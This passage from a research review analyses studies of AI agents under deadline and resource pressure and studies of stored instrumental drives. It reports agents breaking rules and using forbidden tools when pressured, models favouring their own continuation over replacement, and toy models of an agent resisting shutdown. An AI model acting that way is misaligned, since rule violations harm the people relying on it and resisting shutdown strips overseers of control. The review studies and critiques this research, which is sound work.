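| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 4.6 |

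All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's rate of rule-breaking rose from about 29% to 46%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion because it achieved more goals under pressure, but three of the five models achieved fewer.

They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse by helping a model justify breaking a rule. The rationalisation score measures this from 0, a firm refusal, to 5, an elaborate argument for the violation. A second model assigned the scores, which matched the majority of human raters in 92% of 300 sampled cases. Models with higher scores tended to lose more rule-following, but the correlation is only about 0.5 across five models, which chance could easily produce. The stronger models also started with higher levels of rule-following, so they could drop further. Relative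 to their starting levels, GPT-4o lost 23% and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, lost 24%.

Asking models to check their own plans for violations made little difference. With this check, GPT-4o's drop in rule-following grew from 16.6 to 18.0 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's shrank from 13.0 to 12.2. The study is good evidence that capable models write justifications for breaking rules, but weak evidence that their reasoning makes them break more rules.

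Jiang and Tang then added a separate step that removed urgent language and error messages before the task reached the planning model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6. Either the cleaned-up summary still conveyed the pressure, or something else about the high-pressure tasks caused most of GPT-4o's drop.

### Does pressure build up over a run?

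In a follow-up, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose that pressure accumulates as an agent works. Leaving out a term for each model's sensitivity, their formula is

pressure = (work still required / resources left) × urgency

Pressure rises when setbacks add work and as each step uses up resources. Once it exceeds the weight the agent gives to safety, breaking a rule becomes the agent's best option. Suppose a task needs 20 more steps, the agent has 40 left and urgency is 1, so the pressure is 20/40, or 0.5. If the next 30 steps achieve nothing, the pressure rises to 20/10, or 2.

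Jiang and colleagues also say that pressure must soar near the end of any run, even one without setbacks. Their formula does not imply this, because an agent that makes steady progress also has less work left. After 10 useful steps in the example, pressure is 10/30, or 0.33, which is lower than at the start.

Jiang and colleagues propose that pressure accumulates over time, but they did not measure this. They call their equations conceptual abstractions, and their results table repeats figures from the earlier study, which compare agents under low and high pressure but do not follow them over time. The earlier study found that agents followed fewer rules when trips took more than 50 steps to plan or when tools were unreliable. But a model may also lose track of rules in a long record of its own work, even when the rules don't conflict with its goal.

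In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) measured behaviour over time. Eight models managed investments or set wages for 30 periods, with memory that persisted throughout. Their performance target became harder to meet after every ten periods. In a matched set of runs, the target stayed at its initial level.

| Average rate of violations | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
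|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, rising target | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Wages, rising target | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Either task, fixed target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Violations began when the models could no longer reach the target legally. In the last ten wage periods, for instance, the cost target was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum wage was 2,320. In matched runs with an easy target, 30 periods of work alone did not cause violations. The change was sudden partly because the targets rose in steps. But if pressure were still building up, the average for investments should have kept rising in the last ten periods, and it did not.

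Violations varied by rule and by model. GPT-5.4 exceeded the investment limit at every opportunity in the last 20 periods but never paid less than the minimum wage. Three of the eight models never broke the wage rule, while Qwen3-Max broke it every time in the last ten periods.

### Deadlines, shortages and threats

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of pressure described in text. Twelve models worked on simulated tasks in areas such as computer security and biology. Each task came with a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the instructions warned of the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The experimenters then sent up to twelve increasingly forceful messages and recorded whether the model ever used the forbidden tool.

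Without these messages, models used it in 18.6% of tasks on average. By the end of the full sequence, they had used it in 46.9%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, 10.5% (up from 2.2%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0% (up from 37.1%).

| Subject of the messages | Average use of the forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% |
| Scarce resources | 48.2% |
| Weaker oversight | 48.2% |
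| Deadlines | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent itself | 45.3% |
| Offers of influence | 42.8% |

Threats to restrict or replace the agent had no more effect than messages saying that a business was losing money. This is some evidence against these models having a strong stored drive to protect themselves, though the messages may also have differed in other ways.

The comparison with the baseline exaggerates the effect of pressure, because a model had one round in which to misuse the tool without pressure and up to thirteen in the full sequence. GPT-4o's baseline rate was 4.7%. If it had the same chance of misusing the tool in every round, it would do so in 46.5% of tasks after thirteen rounds, and Sehwag and colleagues observed 46.1%. Repetition cannot explain every result, since the same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached 77.8%. The calculation also gives 25% for o3,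 more than twice the actual figure, so it probably overstates the effect of repetition.

The timing suggests that the messages mattered for GPT-4o too. About 22% of its eventual violations came in the round after the first and mildest message, compared with 8.5% in the round before it. But by then the safe tool had also failed. Sending some agents neutral messages, such as a request to continue, would separate the effect of pressure from the effects of failure and repetition.

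More activity can create a similar problem. In *BazaarBench* (2026), agents traded goods in a simulated marketplace. When their instructions included sales targets and deadlines, they tried to promise one item to several buyers 107 times instead of 71, and the number rose for all five models. But the agents also agreed to 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, so the rate of such attempts rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 per 100 deals.

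A deadline can also be a good reason to choose differently. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models recommend a supplier under a rule that large purchases must come from certified firms. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others and took 7 or 8 days to deliver instead of 2 or 3. When the prompt stated the rule as a plain fact and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time after an employee appealed to a deadline, though some had rarely complied even without one.

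Models resisted other kinds of pressure better than deadlines. In the same setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the rule 67% of the time when an employee bluntly overruled it, but only 9% of the time when the employee cited a deadline. Telling the models to obey the law whatever the user said restored full compliance under the deadline in only one of the twelve. The others complied between 0% and 45% of the time.

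### Is this like human stress?

In the food experiments, stressed people kept making a practised choice after it had stopped being useful. The agents mostly did the opposite. They first followed the rule or tried the safe tool, then under pressure switched to a response that would achieve the goal. If following the rule was their trained default, pressure moved them away from it.

The agents' explanations are also closer to planning than to a cached response, because the agents reasoned from consequences toward a violation. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations, and in 96% of them the agent's reasoning mentioned the rule. In *PropensityBench*, agents most often justified using the forbidden tool by saying that the task could not be completed without it. The agent in the Tokyo example noted that it had tried every train, that following the rule would mean failure and that arriving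 on time mattered more.

However, a model's written reasons do not always show what produced its choice. The model might have a trained tendency to finish tasks even if that means breaking rules, and add a justification afterwards, in which case the violation would be the default after all. Researchers could test this by cutting the reasoning short while leaving the description of pressure unchanged. Violations should become rarer if the reasoning produces them, but stay as common or become more common if they come from a default. None of these pressure studies included that test.

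Some models' refusals to use the forbidden tool looked like a shallow response to its name. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's use of it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

Pressure described in a prompt could change models' behaviour in at least three ways. Models learn from text in which stressed people cut corners, so they may imitate those people. They may give more weight to the goal and less to the rule because the prompt describes the goal as more important. Or the pressure may make their reasoning less effective, by distracting them from the rule or leading them to think less.

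| Test | Imitation of stressed people | Changed weighing of goals | Less effective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the same deadline and stakes in calm language | Violations mostly disappear | Violations remain | Violations may fall |
| Add a permitted option that also meets the deadline | Some violations remain | Violations disappear | Some violations remain |
| Include an unrelated problem in the same task | Answers may get worse | Answers stay as good | Answers get worse |
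| Require longer reasoning | No clear prediction | Little change | Violations fall |

The best-supported explanation so far is that pressure in the prompt changes how agents weigh their goals. The agents that Ling and colleagues tested broke rules when a numerical target became impossible to meet legally, but not when the target was easy. In the supplier experiment, Gemini 3 Flash followed a firmly worded rule every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% of the time when it mentioned a small and unlikely fine, and every time when the fine was large and likely. Comparing costs would produce this pattern, whereas it is not obvious that imitating a stressed employee would.

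The negotiation experiment gives some support to the imitation explanation, because an urgent reminder had more effect than an exact countdown. But the reminder also told the agents to act with urgency, so they may have been following that instruction. Less effective reasoning is most plausible as an explanation for the smallest model in Jiang and Tang's study, which broke many rules but rarely argued for doing so. Jiang and Tang attribute its failures mainly to forgetting the rules.

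The clearest experiment would vary described and real pressure independently. Some agents would read about a deadline, some would have their reasoning cut short, some would face both, and some neither. The experimenters would give all agents the same number of attempts and fix the length of reasoning for those whose reasoning was not cut short. If reading about a deadline still caused violations, shorter reasoning could not be the reason. If cutting reasoning short caused violations in agents that had not read about a deadline, the result would be much closer to what theories of cached values predict for people.

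## Would a starved agent fall back on stored instrumental drives?

An *instrumental drive* is a tendency to seek something, such as energy, money or continued operation, that was first useful as a means to other ends. If an agent stores the value of such means, a shortage of computation might bring out drives that it would override if it had time to plan. The argument has four premises:

1. The same means help with many tasks, so they come up repeatedly in training.
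2. Training gives these means a stored value of their own.
3. That value persists after the means has stopped being useful.
4. When computation is scarce, stored values have more influence on what the agent does.

The better-known argument about dangerous drives is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that capable agents with very different goals would all find power and survival useful. Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in 2012. On this account, an agent works out that power helps rather than relying on a stored drive, so giving it less computation should make the drive weaker.

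### Do useful means recur in training?

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that something can be useful for many goals without being something many agents will pursue. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent may also seek some power without being at all willing to disempower humanity to get more.

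The argument about stored drives requires that the agent has often obtained the means in training and earned a reward afterwards. The effect could then be strong. Suppose an agent trains on ten kinds of task, succeeds 100 times at each, and needs a key every time. If the stored values start at 0, and each success moves the values of both the key and that task's goal 1% of the way toward 1, each goal ends up with a value of 0.63. The key ends up with a value of almost 1, because its value rose with all 1,000 successes.

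How often this happens depends on the agent. A game character that dies early earns nothing more, so nearly every game rewards staying alive. A language model trained to answer single questions has no comparable experience, because the exchange ends after the answer whether it is good or bad. Agents trained on long computer tasks are a more plausible case, since they often need files, permissions and computing time to finish. A language model could also pick up a tendency toward self-preservation from text by people who want to live, but that tendency would not be a cached value, because no reward would have created it.

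### An agent that kept collecting keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example of a drive that persisted after it stopped being useful. An agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test reversed this ratio.

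The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because it encountered them more often than rewards, which made them easier to learn about.

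The agent had learned to seek keys, but it may not have done so because of a cached value. One part of its network estimated how good each situation was, and another chose actions. In a different game, the estimates were highest beside the wall where a coin had always been in training. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there. It was following a learned tendency to move right, even when this took it away from the place with the highest estimate.

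It is also unclear whether the agent valued keys for their own sake or still expected them to open chests. In training, more keys had always meant more reward, so the agent had no reason to learn that it could have too many. An agent that planned carefully but believed that every key would open another chest would have behaved the same way. A rat in a devaluation test, by contrast, has had the chance to learn that the food is now bad. The maze agent was also not short of computation, so the experiment doesn't show how scarcity would affect it.

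Later experiments found that more varied training usually removes such behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields earned no reward but protected the agent from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps.

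In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the key maze, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. With ordinary training, the agent collected too many keys unless about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys. Rarer exceptions may not be enough because they have little effect on average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have surplus keys, earning nothing on those levels would lower an agent's average reward by at most 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

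To fix this, they trained the agent more on levels where its score fell furthest below the best possible score. When the program could calculate the best score exactly, the most advanced version of this method worked even if only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys. When the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in the key maze, because agents seldom reached a high score by chance where chests were rare.

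Thorstad doubts that broadly trained language models would repeat the key collector's mistake, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring chests is a bad idea. His point about varied training fits the later experiments. But being able to explain a mistake is weak evidence that a model will avoid it. The coding agents edited code even after finding that it already worked. Shah and colleagues found a similar error in Gopher, an older language model. They gave it ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" But Gopher had picked up this pattern from its prompt, so it was not a value stored in training.

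### When a means becomes a goal

A stored means can also become a goal that the agent plans for. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider trained networks that search for ways to achieve their own goals. Training might give such a network a substitute for the intended goal, so that it doesn't have to work out each time what leads to reward. They compare this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain.

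Treating an instrumental goal as a final goal saves computation, as a cached value does, but longer thinking can correct only the cached value. If an agent has a high cached value for keys, it can override that value by planning and finding that no chests are left. If having keys has become a final goal, planning only helps the agent get more of them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm a small confusion of this kind can do. In its example, an agent starts in a waiting state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, receives a large reward and returns to waiting. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the waiting state at each step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

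Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good. The agent can collect 5 per step by staying there, while a full round would average only 105 / 102, or about 1.03, per step. A perfect planner therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, and the people it works for lose 1 at every step. More computation would not help, because the mistake is in the agent's reward function.

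Designers can make this mistake without writing any rewards by hand. Many systems learn what people want from their choices. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream for their health, a system that doesn't account for the reason may infer that they enjoy vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps by where they lead, a standard method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the reward.

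### Two agents short of computation

To see what scarcity would do, suppose that an agent combines planned and cached values with the formula from the two-step task,

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × cached value

and that a shortage of computation lowers the planning weight w.

Imagine a robot that can gather energy or get on with its task. Gathering energy was often useful in training, so it has a cached value of 6, compared with 4 for the task. The battery is now full, and planning gives gathering a value of 2 and the task a value of 8. The robot gathers energy needlessly if

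6 − 4w > 4 + 4w

which is true when w is below 0.25.

A second agent can accept being shut down or resist. Its training rewarded accepting, so the cached values are 6 for accepting and 1 for resisting. But it has an unfinished goal, and when it works out the consequences it gives accepting a value of 3 and resisting a value of 5. It resists if

1 + 4w > 6 − 3w

which is true only when w is above about 0.71.

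| Planning weight (w) | Robot: gather energy / do task | Other agent: accept / resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **5.2** / 4.8 | **5.4** / 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 / **6.0** | **4.5** / 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 / **7.2** | 3.6 / **4.2** |

Cutting the planning weight from 0.8 to 0.2 makes the robot waste time and the other agent safe to switch off. Scarcity can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether the drive is in the cached values or in the plans.

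Practice could change both results if it gradually moves the agents' cached values toward their planned values. Once the values have moved halfway, the robot prefers the task to gathering at any planning weight, so its problem disappears. But the agent facing shutdown now resists at lower planning weights than before. Its cached values are 4.5 for accepting and 3 for resisting, and it resists whenever the planning weight w is above about 0.43. A reliable habit of accepting shutdown might not last in an agent that keeps learning from its own plans.

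Whether a shortage lowers w depends on the agent's design. It does in a game-playing program whose search starts from a trained preference, but not in a robot that brakes when its planner misses a deadline.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, offers some support for the robot case. It holds that rewards strengthen the processes in an agent that led to them. The agent ends up with many separate influences ("shards") that become active in situations like those where they formed. One of these could favour gathering energy even when the task no longer requires it. But shards can also use planning, so the theory does not by itself predict that a shortage of computation would strengthen them.

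The shutdown case is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Turner and others proved in 2021 that, in a simplified setting, the best strategy for most possible goals tends to keep options open, but the theorem applies to agents that never run short of computation. Hubinger and colleagues describe how an agent with limited computation could look safer than it is. If the easiest way to reach its goal is harmless, it behaves well until it has run long enough to find a more complicated, harmful one.

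They also warn that penalising slow networks during training could have two opposite effects. The penalty should make training less likely to produce a network that searches for ways to achieve its own goals. But if training produces one anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue convenient substitutes for the intended goal. Limiting computation during training could therefore create the kind of drive that limiting it later would not remove.

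Thorstad's objection applies to both cases. The numbers depend on the assumption that gathering energy or resisting shutdown has a substantial value somewhere in the agent, but no known example of an agent learning the wrong goal involves a desire for power strong enough to threaten humanity.

### Does reasoning weaken self-preservation in language models?

Two studies appear to give opposite answers. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to advise a company on whether to replace one AI system with another. Each of 1,000 scenarios gave test scores for both systems, with the new one up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the old system and once as the new one. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended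 the system it was playing both times. Random answers would give a rate of 25%.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. When the experimenters varied reasoning within a model or between closely related models, more reasoning went with lower rates:

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% (low effort) | 37.9% (high effort) |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% (thinking off) | 41.6% (thinking on) |
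| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% (version without reasoning) | 33.2% (reasoning version) |

The gpt-oss-20b result is the most useful because its rate at medium effort, 54.8%, fell in between. Turning thinking off can change a model in other ways, and the two versions of Qwen3-30B had different training.

These results look like the robot case, in which a default loses influence as the model thinks more. The overall difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models is much less clear. The 13 models the researchers classed as reasoning models averaged 40% and the other ten averaged 48%, but rates varied so widely within each group that chance could easily explain the gap. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model with the highest score on a hard science test, had a rate of 61.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had a rate of 13.8%.

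A bigger problem is that the test may measure advocacy. A debater who always argued for the assigned side would score 100% on self-preservation without caring which system survived. Some prompts encouraged advocacy by telling the model to speak as the system described, and one asked whether the company should "fight to retain it". One answer in each pair also has little to do with self-preservation, since the new system is not yet in use and would lose only an opportunity.

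Migliarini and colleagues reply that models usually agreed with a neutral adviser when they played the new system but often disagreed when they played the old one. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from resisting replacement. But advocacy would produce the same pattern. The new system always had the better average score, so a model that argued for whichever system it played would disagree with a neutral adviser mostly when it played the old one.

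Changes to the prompt give mixed evidence. Qwen3-30B without reasoning still had a rate of 32.1% when told to accept replacement, so either the assigned role or a preference for surviving was strong enough to compete with a direct instruction. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate by 8.7 points without reasoning and 16.5 points with it. The model may have treated its successor as a continuation of itself, or it may have been acting as an advocate and had less of a difference to argue about.

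A low rate does not guarantee good judgement either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, but in about 24% of scenarios it recommended against its own side in both roles. When the researchers used real models and their published scores, it often agreed to be replaced even by models with worse results.

In the other study, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. In one question, they told the model that its developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, then asked how the model felt about this. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek-R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%.

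Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, while doubting whether the feeling was real. This resembles the agent that has learned to accept shutdown and changes its answer after more thought. But Claude mostly described its feelings rather than working out what shutdown would prevent it from doing. The questions measured what it said, and choosing "not okay" did not affect whether it was switched off.

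Gema and colleagues also chose this question set from 15 safety-related sets because it showed a clear trend. Most of the others showed little change or no consistent pattern. Picking the clearest of 15 makes it more likely that chance contributed to the trend.

The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right. A model that reasons more might argue less for an assigned role and also write more about its inner life. Neither result shows what an agent would do if it could prevent its own shutdown and had little time to think.

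### A devaluation test for AI agents

In a better test, experimenters would make a means useless and check whether the agent still seeks it when given different amounts of computation. The key maze is a good place to start, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues can calculate the best possible score for each maze level exactly and so measure how much each needless key lowers the score. The agent would need a planner whose search the experimenters could shorten or lengthen, and the original key-collecting agent had no such planner.

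Training would include some mazes with surplus keys, so the agent could learn when a key is not worth collecting. In separate mazes without keys, it would learn that a blue light means all chests are unlocked. The test would put keys, chests and the blue light together for the first time. As in the experiments with rats, the agent would have to combine two things it had learned separately, so the experimenters would turn off learning and withhold rewards during the test.

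They would also need to check that the agent understood the light, for instance by seeing whether it went straight to a chest when no keys were nearby. The results could then distinguish between different sources of key-seeking:

| Why the agent seeks keys | Keys useless, short search | Keys useless, long search | Keys useful again, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cached value | Collects them | Ignores them | Collects them |
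| Works out that they help | Ignores them | Ignores them | Collects more of them |
| Wants them for their own sake | Collects those within easy reach | Collects more of them | Collects more of them |

To separate a cached value from a simple habit, experimenters could put two kinds of key in the maze. The agent would have collected both kinds equally often, but they would have opened chests with different rewards. These keys would work like the two responses in the test proposed earlier for people.

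A similar test for a language-model agent could use continued operation as the means. The agent would work on a long task in an isolated computer system and learn that it was about to be shut down. In some runs this would happen before it finished the task, and in others after it had saved its work and had nothing left to do. An agent that delayed the shutdown only when work remained would probably be treating survival as a means. If it also delayed the shutdown when no work remained, varying its reasoning budget could help show why, because a larger budget should weaken the effect of a cached value but not that of a desire to survive for its own sake.

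The experimenters should vary only the length of the agent's reasoning and should not assign the agent a character to play. In matching runs, the system would be about to shut down another program that the agent had been looking after. If the agent protected that program as often as it protected itself, it would be hard to attribute its behaviour to self-preservation.

Such an experiment would be much easier to run than its human equivalent. About 120 runs at each reasoning budget would give 80% power to detect a drop from 30% to 15% in how often an agent delayed the shutdown. But repeated runs of one model show only how that model behaves. To learn whether a kind of training produces stored drives, researchers would have to train several agents separately, some with the experience that is supposed to create the drive and some without it.
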